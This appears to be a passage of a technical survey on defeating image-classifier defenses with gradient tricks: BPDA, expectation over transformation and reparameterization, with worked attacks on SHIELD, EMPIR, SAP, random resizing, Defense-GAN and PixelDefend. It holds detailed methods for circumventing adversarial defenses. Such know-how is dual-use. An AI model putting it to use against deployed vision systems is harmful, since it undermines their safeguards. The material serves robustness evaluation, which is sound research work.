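The best approximation depends on whether it also runs on the forward pass. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) simulates what social networks do to uploaded pictures, so the approximation has to reproduce the compressed image itself. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the cubic was closer to real JPEG than a Fourier series approximation at every quality setting. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also uses the cubic on both passes, and builds a smooth remainder function from it for defenses that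 alter an image's hue. Athalye and colleagues had failed when they used substitutes on both passes, but their ramp turns a bit of 1 into values as low as 0.06, whereas the cubic is never more than 1/8 away from the rounded value.

*TAFIM* (2021) instead measured the effect on the final task, which was to train a network to perturb photos of faces so that image-manipulation software fails on them. Using the sine on both passes worked best. Using real rounding on the forward pass and the sine's slope on the backward pass came close, and leaving out the rounding did worse. This supports modeling the rounding, although the gradients were used to train a network, not to attack a classifier directly. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the cubic, the straight-through estimator and random noise in place of rounding all hurt performance when training a classifier with JPEG inside it.

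Differentiable JPEG has also defeated SHIELD, a defense built on compression. SHIELD takes a majority vote of four networks, each retrained on images at a different JPEG quality. Before classification, it compresses different patches of the image at randomly chosen qualities. The original evaluation assumed an attacker who did not know about these measures, and reported that SHIELD reduced the accuracy loss from 57.19% to 16.3%. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker full knowledge. Its attack averaged the logits over all four networks and all four qualities, and ran 20 steps of PGD through the differentiable JPEG with a budget of 16/255.

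SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked ImageNet images correctly. It assigned 643 of the 1,000 to the attacker's target class, which was always the class that the differentiable version of the ensemble had ranked least likely. The targeted success rate fell from 64.3% to 48.9% when Cornelius and colleagues trained the four networks from scratch, which made the networks' weights less alike. The researchers did not run the same attack with the identity function in place of the differentiable JPEG, so the result doesn't show how much the differentiable JPEG contributed.

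### Votes and low-precision networks

SHIELD's majority vote also needed a substitute, such as averaging the logits, because a small change in one network's output usually leaves the vote unchanged. A similar replacement was central to Tramèr and colleagues' attack on EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision. One of EMPIR's three CIFAR-10 networks has full precision. The other two store each activation (the output of a unit inside the network) in 2 bits, and one stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2.

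EMPIR's original evaluation already used a BPDA-style gradient for the low-precision parts, and reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the gradient did not flow properly through the ensemble as a whole. They replaced the vote with the average of the three probability vectors,

$$\hat{f}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_3(x)\big),$$

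and ran 100 steps of PGD on the usual loss. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original one.

The average can disagree with the vote. If two networks give the wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the third gives the correct class a probability of 1, the vote is wrong, but the average still favors the correct class by 0.6 to 0.4. An attacker who relied on the average alone would miss this success. Tramèr and colleagues knew of the mismatch but tried the simple version first, and it was enough. Since they changed both the treatment of the vote and the number of steps, their result doesn't separate the two effects.

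### Loops and trained imitations

Relaxations are harder to use when a defense repeats a discrete operation many times. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) proposed a defense that runs an attack on each image before classifying it. The defense starts from a random point near the image and takes 13 PGD steps to fool a second, simpler network $f_b$. The classifier is trained on images altered this way. The alteration is deliberately large, changing each pixel by up to 0.2, while the attacker is allowed only 0.031.

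This distance made the identity a worse substitute. When $f_b$ was untrained, altered images differed from the originals by only 0.005 on average, and the defense kept 30.6% accuracy under BPDA with the identity. With an adversarially trained $f_b$, the distance was 0.272 and the accuracy was 80.5%.

Xiao and Zheng therefore tried to differentiate through the loop. Each step contains a sign function and a projection, neither of which has a useful derivative everywhere. They tried replacing the sign function with the soft sign $u/(1+|u|)$ and the hyperbolic tangent $\tanh(u)$, which both rise smoothly from $-1$ to $1$. For the projection, they used a slope of 1 within the allowed range and $1/(1+|u|)^2$ outside it, where the true slope is zero. With the random start switched off, the attack found adversarial examples if the loop had one or two steps, but hardly any if it had more than about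 five. Xiao and Zheng attribute this to approximation errors that build up from step to step.

The scale of the substitutes may also have contributed. In the loop, $u$ is a derivative of $f_b$'s loss with respect to a pixel. If these derivatives are typically around 0.001, the real sign function rises by 2 over a range of 0.002, an average slope of 1,000. Neither smooth version has a slope above 1, so both change far less than the sign function does over this range, and the backward pass through each step is close to the identity. That would fit the success against short loops, since two steps at the paper's usual settings move a pixel by at most 0.067. The attacker could use $\tanh(1000u)$, but multiplying many steep slopes together might make the gradient explode.

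Xiao and Zheng also tried to train a network to imitate the whole loop. This method needs no knowledge of how a component works, only the ability to run it:

1. Run the component $g$ on many images and record its outputs.
2. Train a differentiable network $h$ to minimize the average of $\|h(x) - g(x)\|^2$.
3. Check the error on images that were not used in training.
4. Attack the defended model, using $h$ to compute the derivative of $g$.

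Their imitation failed at the third step. It fitted the CIFAR-10 training images well, but its error on test images stayed high, and the attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even a low test error would not have ensured a useful gradient, because the training objective compares only outputs. An attacker could also train $h$ on pairs of nearby images, so that it reproduces how $g$'s output changes between them. Random components, such as this randomly started loop, are harder to imitate because the same image produces different outputs.

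The 80.2% accuracy that Xiao and Zheng measured under their BPDA attacks is therefore only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy, and weak evidence that the defense works.

Sometimes the attacker can avoid the non-differentiable part altogether. Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort. They make this point about a detector that rejects an image if random noise easily changes its label, or if the image lies unusually far from the nearest class boundary. The detector's designers had attacked it with a loss of four weighted terms, two of which required BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues instead generated an adversarial example that the classifier labeled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the clean image for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

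### Changing derivatives that already exist

Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient in a network that is already differentiable. Researchers have applied this idea to transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target network and instead computes adversarial examples on another network, called the surrogate, then tries them on the target. The surrogate's exact gradient is the right direction for fooling the surrogate but may not be the right direction for fooling other networks.

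Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, studied two common operations that block much of the gradient. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(z, 0)$, so its derivative is zero whenever $z$ is negative. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so in a window of four values, three receive no gradient. When Wang and colleagues randomly set more of the gradient to zero, fewer adversarial examples transferred. Replacing zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones increased transfer, and replacing all of them worked best. For max-pooling, replacing about 30% of the zeros worked best.

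Their method, Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), leaves the forward pass alone and changes both derivatives. For ReLU, it uses the derivative of a smooth relative called SiLU,

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The substitute derivative is 0.26 at $z = -0.5$, where ReLU's derivative is 0, and 1.09 at $z = 2$, where ReLU's is 1. For max-pooling, BPA divides the gradient among the values in each window in proportion to $e^{tz}$, so a larger $t$ gives more of the gradient to the largest value. With $t = 10$, the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in a window receive about 72%, 26%, 1% and 0.5% of the gradient, whereas the exact derivative gives all of it to the 0.5.

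Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images with a 50-layer surrogate and nine target networks. They compared it with LinBP, an earlier method that sets the ReLU derivative to 1 everywhere. They also combined both methods with stronger transfer attacks, including VMI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient across iterations, and SSA, which varies the image's frequency content. The success rates below are averages over the nine targets.

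| Attack | Exact gradient | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 45.2% | 53.5% |
| SSA | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.5% |

The changed derivatives more than doubled PGD's success rate, but BPA's advantage over LinBP shrank to about two points with SSA. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to a gradient that reflects the loss more precisely, but the exact gradient is already the derivative of the surrogate's loss. The changed gradient more likely helps because it depends less on which units happen to be switched off in the surrogate, a detail that other networks don't share. Three of the nine targets had undergone adversarial training and remained much harder to fool. Against the most resistant one, BPA raised PGD's success rate from 5.5% to 12.4%.

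## Averaging gradients over a defense's randomness

When a defense is random, even a correct gradient can mislead an attacker, because it describes the model under one random draw and the model makes a new draw when it classifies the finished image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging gradients over many draws.

### From physical objects to random defenses

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT to fool classifiers in the physical world. An adversarial image often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. They therefore searched for an image $x'$ that works on average over a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, lighting changes and camera noise:

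$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

Here $y_{\text{target}}$ is the class the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how different the two images look after the transformation. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 random transformations each, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average. Another test used a 3D-printed turtle with an optimized surface pattern. In 100 photos from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, some other wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice.

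A randomized defense applies the random transformation itself, so the same search works against it. The attack is easier in one respect, because a white-box attacker knows the defense's distribution exactly, while the turtle's makers had to guess the distribution of viewpoints and lighting. However, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so randomness could in principle use up some of the attacker's perturbation budget.

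### The average gradient

Suppose a defense chooses among $K$ transformations with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and let $L_i(x)$ be the loss under transformation $i$. The expected loss is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[L_i(x)] = \nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i L_i(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \nabla_x L_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L_i(x)].$$

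The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the average of the gradients of single draws, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling. The same holds for continuous distributions if the gradients are bounded. If the probabilities depend on $x$, however, the gradient has a second term, $\sum_i L_i(x) \nabla_x p_i$, which the sampled gradients leave out.

To use this in PGD, the attacker replaces the single gradient at each step with an average:

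1. Make $m$ fresh draws of the defense's random numbers.
2. For each draw, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image before the defense.
3. Average the $m$ gradients and use the signs of the average for the PGD step.

After the last step, the attacker tests the finished image on new draws.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software wrapper that replaces a classifier's predictions and gradients with their averages over a chosen number of random transformations.

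Suppose the derivative for one pixel is $+3$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The mean is $+1$, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The mean of ten draws is negative only if at most two of them are $+3$, which happens with probability $56/1024$, or about 5.5%.

| Draws averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wrong sign | 50% | 18.8% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

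If one draw has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $m$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The number of draws needed for a reliable sign therefore grows with $(\sigma/\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the true mean. If the two values were $+2.1$ and $-1.9$, the spread would be the same but the mean would be only 0.1, and the mean of ten draws would have the wrong sign about 38% of the time. But that pixel would affect the expected loss only a tenth as much, so a wrong sign there weakens the attack less.

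### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

The attacker can compute a loss for each draw and average the losses, or average the model's outputs and compute one loss from that average. The 2017 objective puts the logarithm inside the expectation, so it averages losses. When Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to defenses in 2018, they wrote the objective as an average of outputs.

Averaging the losses and averaging the logits give the draws different weights. Suppose a model has two classes and two equally likely draws, and let $d$ be the true class's logit minus the wrong one's, with $d = 6$ in the first draw and $d = -2$ in the second. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, whose slope has size $1/(1+e^{d})$. This is 0.0025 for the first draw and 0.88 for the second, so an attacker who averages losses puts almost all the weight on the second draw, where the model is already wrong. If the attacker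 averages the logits first, the mean of $d$ is 2 and both draws get the same weight of 0.12.

Averaging logits is the natural choice against a defense that does the same. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a purifier that makes many small random updates to the image, defines its classifier by the expected logits

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}[f(T(x))],$$

where $T(x)$ is the randomly purified image. But the gradient computed from a few averaged logits is a biased estimate, because the loss is not linear in the logits. The attacker also needs the outputs of all draws before starting any backward pass. Averaging losses avoids both problems, since each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss.

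### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. In each layer, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) picks units at random $r$ times, with replacement. The chance of picking unit $j$ each time is its share of the layer's total activation, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$. SAP sets every unit that it never picked to zero and scales up the others:

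$$h_j \leftarrow \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{r}}.$$

The divisor is the probability of picking the unit at least once, so the unit's average output stays the same. If $r = 100$, SAP keeps a unit with a 5% share 99.4% of the time and hardly changes its output. It keeps a unit with a 0.1% share only 9.5% of the time, and multiplies its output by 10.5 when it does.

Dhillon and colleagues had already worked out that an attacker should follow the average gradient, which they estimated by sampling. Most of their tests used this estimate for a single FGSM step. They also plotted an iterative attack in the SAP paper and reported that it was noisier and took much more computation than the same attack on the ordinary network, although Athalye and colleagues write that they tested only the single-step attack.

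Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step of an iterative attack. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because SAP's divisor is very close to zero for units with tiny shares. For a share of $p_j = 10^{-9}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1-p_j$ to exactly 1, so the divisor becomes zero.

With both changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, it stayed below 10% even under the stricter rule that an attack succeeds only if the model misclassifies the image in all ten of ten draws. The attack worked even though its sampled gradients omitted the $\nabla_x p_i$ part of the derivative, which exists because SAP's probabilities depend on the activations and therefore on the image.

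### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) randomized a network's input without changing the network. Their defense enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of zeros. They considered it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 possible patterns together and thought that such an attack might not even converge.

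Instead, they attacked 21 fixed patterns at once and tested the results on fresh random ones. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 500 images that it had originally classified correctly:

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 attacked patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 10 brightness levels | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool, iterative | 0.6% | 81.3% |
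| Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), iterative | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks almost always succeeded on the patterns they had optimized for, but usually failed on others. An attack can adjust 268,203 values in a 299×299 color image, so it can find a change that exploits details of 21 particular patterns, much as a network can memorize a small training set. DeepFool and C&W also look for the smallest change that works, which leaves little margin when the pattern differs. In a separate test with four possible positions, one pixel apart, Xie and colleagues ran C&W on three of them. The classifier's accuracy was 0.8% on those three and 70.2% on the fourth.

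Athalye and colleagues report 32.8% for the strongest original attack and say that the fixed ensemble caused overfitting. But the 32.8% comes from FGSM, which overfit little, since accuracy under it differed by only 2.4 points between attacked and random patterns. FGSM was a weak attack regardless, and overfitting explains why the iterative attacks did even worse.

An attacker who draws new patterns at every step cannot specialize in a fixed set of them. The attacker also doesn't need to try all 12,528 patterns, because the error of the average gradient depends on the number of draws and the spread of the gradients, not on how many patterns exist. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 8 brightness levels, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule, and reached their randomly chosen target class every time.

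### Combining averaging with BPDA

If a defense is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker runs the real defense $g_i$ on each draw and uses the derivative of a substitute $h$ on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g_i(x)}.$$

When the substitute is the identity, this is the average of the classifier's gradients at $m$ differently processed versions of the image. The attacks on image quilting and total variance minimization used this average.

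Averaging reduces the error due to random draws but not the error due to the substitute. If the substitute shifts every gradient by the same vector $b$, the expected squared error of the average is $\|b\|^2 + \sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance summed over all pixels. Once the second term is much smaller than the first, more draws hardly help, and the attacker needs a better substitute.

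An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step computes $k \times m$ gradients for each image, so 1,000 steps with 30 draws each require 30,000 gradients. The draws within a step can run in parallel if they fit in memory, but the steps must run one after another.

No single number of draws is enough for every defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 and reported no significant gain from more. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which attacks through a random diffusion purifier, going from 1 draw to 5 helped substantially, while 10 added little and took much longer. But for a random filtering defense tested in *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 at 8/255. At the larger budget, going from 10 draws to 20 accounted for 6.3 of those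 points, so even 20 may have been too few. An attacker can check by doubling the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

### When plain steps do as well

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the averaging in these attacks was necessary. They reran published attacks with one random draw per step, adjusting the number of steps or the step size where needed.

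| Defense | Steps × draws in the original attack | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over a defense's random draws across its steps. This is especially true of the attack on SAP because it used the Adam optimizer, which follows a running average of recent gradients. The attack therefore averaged over draws even when it made only one per step. SAP probably did well in its original evaluation because the evaluation relied on single steps and unstable gradients, not because it averaged too little.

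The table doesn't show that averaging wastes computation, though, because nobody had tried to minimize the computation used by the original attacks. Gao and colleagues also compared attacks that used the same number of gradients. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees, 50 plain steps and 10 steps with five draws each both succeeded on 100% of images, but this defense was too weak to reveal a difference. They then tested a defense that adds random noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range. With 1,000 gradients per image, 100 steps with ten draws each reached the target class 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 plain steps.

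Plain steps can fail against strong randomness because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, so over many steps it averages the signs of the draws instead of the draws themselves. In the example with $+3$ and $-1$, the average gradient is positive, but a plain attack raises and lowers the pixel equally often and makes no progress on average, however many steps it takes. This doesn't happen if the noise is symmetric around the mean, because more than half of the draws then have the right sign.

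Even with symmetric noise, steps in the wrong direction keep pulling pixels away from the edge of the budget, where the attacker usually wants them. If each draw has the right sign 60% of the time, a pixel that has reached the edge will then sit an average of two steps from it. With steps of one brightness level and a budget of eight, a quarter of the budget goes unused. If the noise is also bell-shaped, the mean of ten draws has the right sign about 79% of the time, and the average distance falls to about 0.4 steps. A plain attack can compensate by taking smaller steps, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that plain PGD did better with small steps and EOT with larger ones.

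*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than plain PGD against its random defense and concludes that plain gradients were reliable. Such a result can also mean the defense has too little randomness to matter.

More randomness makes plain attacks less effective, but it also makes the classifier less accurate unless the defender retrains it on randomized images. Gao and colleagues found that retraining removes much of the apparent protection. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, a network classified 14.7% of clean images correctly before retraining, and a targeted attack succeeded on 1.1%. After retraining, clean accuracy was 77.9% and the attack succeeded on 29.5%.

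They also prove the trade-off for a simple model with two bell-shaped classes centered at $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker can move each point by 1, and the defense adds a random shift with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Of those, still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |

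Multiplying the two columns gives 50% in every row, so at this budget the random shift does not increase the share of all points that survive the attack. The shift looks helpful in the last column because it lowers the number of points that were correct before the attack.

### Scoring a random defense

The robust accuracy of a random defense also depends on how the evaluator scores its answers. Let $q$ be the probability that one draw classifies an attacked image correctly. **One-draw** scoring classifies each image once, so the image counts as correct with probability $q$. **Worst-of-N** scoring requires all $N$ draws to be correct, which has probability $q^N$. **Majority-vote** scoring takes the most frequent label over several draws. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues used is the reverse of worst-of-10, because it counts an image as robust if any of the ten draws is correct.

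Here are the results for three attacked images with different values of $q$, assuming that all wrong draws give the same wrong label:

| Rule | $q = 0.95$ | $q = 0.70$ | $q = 0.40$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10 | 59.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| One draw | 95.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 68.3% |
| Majority vote of 11 | 100.0% | 92.2% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| At least one of 10 correct | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

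The same model can score anywhere from 21% to nearly 100% on the same attacked images. Majority voting helps images with $q$ above one half and hurts the others, so it can raise or lower the total score.

*Stochastic Security* argues that a fair evaluation should test the expected classifier $F$, using enough draws to approximate it before declaring an attack successful. This suits a defense that averages its outputs over many draws. If the deployed system answers from a single draw and lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly, worst-of-N describes the risk better.

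Attack software can also apply worst-of-N scoring by accident, if it checks one draw after every step and stops at the first error. With random resizing and padding, Inception-v3 misclassified 2.7% of clean images that it had previously classified correctly. If those errors were spread evenly over the images, an attack that changed nothing would succeed within 100 checks about 94% of the time. Testing the finished image on new draws avoids this. Clean accuracy should be scored by the same rule as robust accuracy, since under the same assumption worst-of-10 scoring would lower it to 76% without any attack.

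## Changing the variable that the attack optimizes

BPDA and EOT both give the attacker a usable gradient for a component that lacks one. Sometimes the attacker can do without that gradient by searching only among inputs that the component leaves unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterization. Against a defended model $f(g(x))$, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ with

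$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and sets $x = h(z)$. (Here $z$ is the new variable, not the preprocessed image.) The defended model's output is then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_z L = J_h(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\Big|_{x=h(z)}.$$

The component $g$ no longer appears, so the attacker only has to differentiate $f$ and $h$, however long the loop inside $g$ is.

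### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The simplest case involves no defense, only the rule that pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared three ways to enforce it:

- **Projection** clips the image after every step, as PGD does. This can disrupt optimizers with momentum, because clipping changes the image without the optimizer taking it into account.
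- **Clipping inside the loss** lets the variable go out of range and clips it only when computing the loss. A pixel that has drifted well above 1 then has a derivative of zero, so the attacker can't detect that lowering it would help.
- **Change of variable** writes each pixel as $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and optimizes $w_i$, which can be any real number.

In the third method, clipping corresponds to $g$. It changes nothing, because every value of $w_i$ already gives a valid pixel.

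The substitution slows changes to pixels near black and white because it saturates there. The slope of a pixel with respect to its variable is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a medium grey but only 0.0002 for a pixel at 0.0001. If the optimizer moves $w_i$ by 0.01 per step, raising a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 20 steps, while raising one from 0.0001 to 0.1 takes about 350. A pixel at exactly 0 would need $w_i = -\infty$. To avoid infinite values, Carlini and Wagner scaled by slightly more than $\frac{1}{2}$.

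On MNIST, with the best loss function, all three methods always succeeded. The mean $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation in the average case was 3.47 with the change of variable, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. So the change of variable did no better than projection, but it works with optimizers such as Adam that don't support limits on the variables. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) returned to simple projection.

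*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) uses the same substitution to enforce an $\ell_\infty$ budget as well. For a pixel at 0.500 and a budget of 0.031, it amounts to

$$x' = 0.469 + 0.062 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1).$$

The saturation now occurs at the edge of the budget, where the attacker usually wants the pixels to be. Once a pixel has used 95% of its budget, the slope is about a tenth of its starting value.

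### Defense-GAN's projection

Athalye and colleagues developed the general method for purifiers, and their main example was a defense for handwritten digits. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator $G$ to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator turns a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image. The set of all images it can produce is its range. Samangouei and colleagues expected adversarial perturbations to lie mostly outside the range, so they replaced each input with a nearby generated image:

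1. Draw $R$ random latent codes.
2. From each one, take $L$ gradient descent steps to reduce the reconstruction error $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$.
3. Keep the code $z^*$ whose image is closest to the input.
4. Classify $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

They used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$ in most tests. An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to unroll the descent, which means treating its 200 steps as 200 layers of a network. One step is $z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Differentiating it with respect to the input gives

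$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta H_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta J_G(z_t)^{\top},$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reconstruction error. The influence of early steps therefore passes through a long product of factors $I - \eta H_t$. Along directions in which the error surface curves downwards, these factors exceed 1, so the derivative can explode.

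The defense runs gradient descent from several random starts and keeps one result, so even an accurate derivative describes only the descent that produced that result. With 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70% with one random start and 98% with ten. Different starts evidently end at quite different images, and a small change to the input can change which one the defense keeps.

Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the loop made the defense resilient to gradient-based attacks, but their own results suggest gradient masking. They ran FGSM with a budget of 0.3 both through the defense and on a separate substitute network, then measured accuracy on MNIST:

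| Classifier | FGSM through the defense | FGSM on a substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4–90.6% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2–93.6% |
| D | 98.0% | 91.6–92.7% |

The attack with less information was more successful against all four classifiers. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run through the defense with no limit on the size of the change, still left the classifiers with between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues took this failure of an unlimited attack as a sign that unrolling had broken the gradients.

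### Searching among generated images

A perfect projection would return every generated image unchanged, so the generator itself can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues looked for a latent code that solves

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight misclassification gets. If $c$ is too small, the image remains correctly classified. If it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The search started from the code that best reproduced $x$ and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image because each step differentiated through $G$ only once.

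This search always found an adversarial example, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. These figures are $\ell_2$ lengths divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the actual lengths are about 2.1 and 1.45. A length of 2.1 is equivalent to turning four or five pixels from black to white. So even a perfect projection would only have forced the attacker to make a change about 1.46 times as long. Part of that increase may be the distance between the original digit and the nearest image that the generator can produce.

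### When the projection moves the image

These examples failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its descent starts from random codes rather than the attacker's code and usually stops at a slightly different image, so $g(G(z)) \neq G(z)$. The attack had also minimized the distortion, which tends to leave an example just across the classifier's decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label.

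Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defense with BPDA, which left 55% accuracy at a distortion of up to 0.0051, or a length of about 4.0. (Their appendix once gives the success rate as 50% instead of 45%.) The identity, the usual substitute for a purifier, approximates this projection poorly. If the range is roughly flat near the image, a perfect projection has a Jacobian $P$ that keeps the part of a change lying along the range and deletes the rest. For the classifier's gradient $v$, $v \cdot Pv = \|Pv\|^2$, which is never negative, so a short step along $v$ does not hurt the attack, but the deleted part of the step still counts toward the distortion budget.

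Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had developed a similar search over latent codes at about the same time. In the 2019 version of their paper, they made it work against the real defense by combining it with EOT:

$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[ M\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

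$M$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, $\tau$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its length. Averaging over 100 noise draws per step favors images whose neighbors are also misclassified, so the image is more likely to stay misclassified after the projection moves it. The budget allows this, since a barely adversarial example needs a perturbation of length about 2.1 and the limit is 4.0. The attack raises the penalty on distance whenever the image exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, instead of fixing $c$ in advance.

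| Settings of the projection | Noise length $\sigma$ | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 20 starts (Athalye and colleagues) | 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 steps, 10 starts (Samangouei and colleagues) | 1 to 3.5 | 5% |

The shorter descent varies more from run to run and needed more noise. For that setting, Jalal and colleagues tried six values of $\sigma$ on each image. If they kept whichever value succeeded against the randomly started defense, some successes may be due to luck. The 3% result doesn't have this problem, and it shows that most of the 55% accuracy left under BPDA was due to the weakness of that attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes Defense-GAN as consistently effective.

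### PixelDefend and the lack of a usable $h$

Reparameterization requires a differentiable function that produces images the purifier leaves unchanged, and PixelDefend does not provide one. *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative model called PixelCNN, which predicts each color value in an image from the values before it. The purifier goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 brightness levels of the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and each choice affects the predictions for all later ones. An image stays unchanged only if every value is already the most probable one within its allowed range, and no obvious smooth formula generates such images.

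Song and colleagues tried to attack an unrolled, differentiable version of PixelDefend, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The 100 failed attempts took about 10 hours. They reported 46% accuracy at a budget of 8 levels for a normally trained classifier. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with BPDA alone. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

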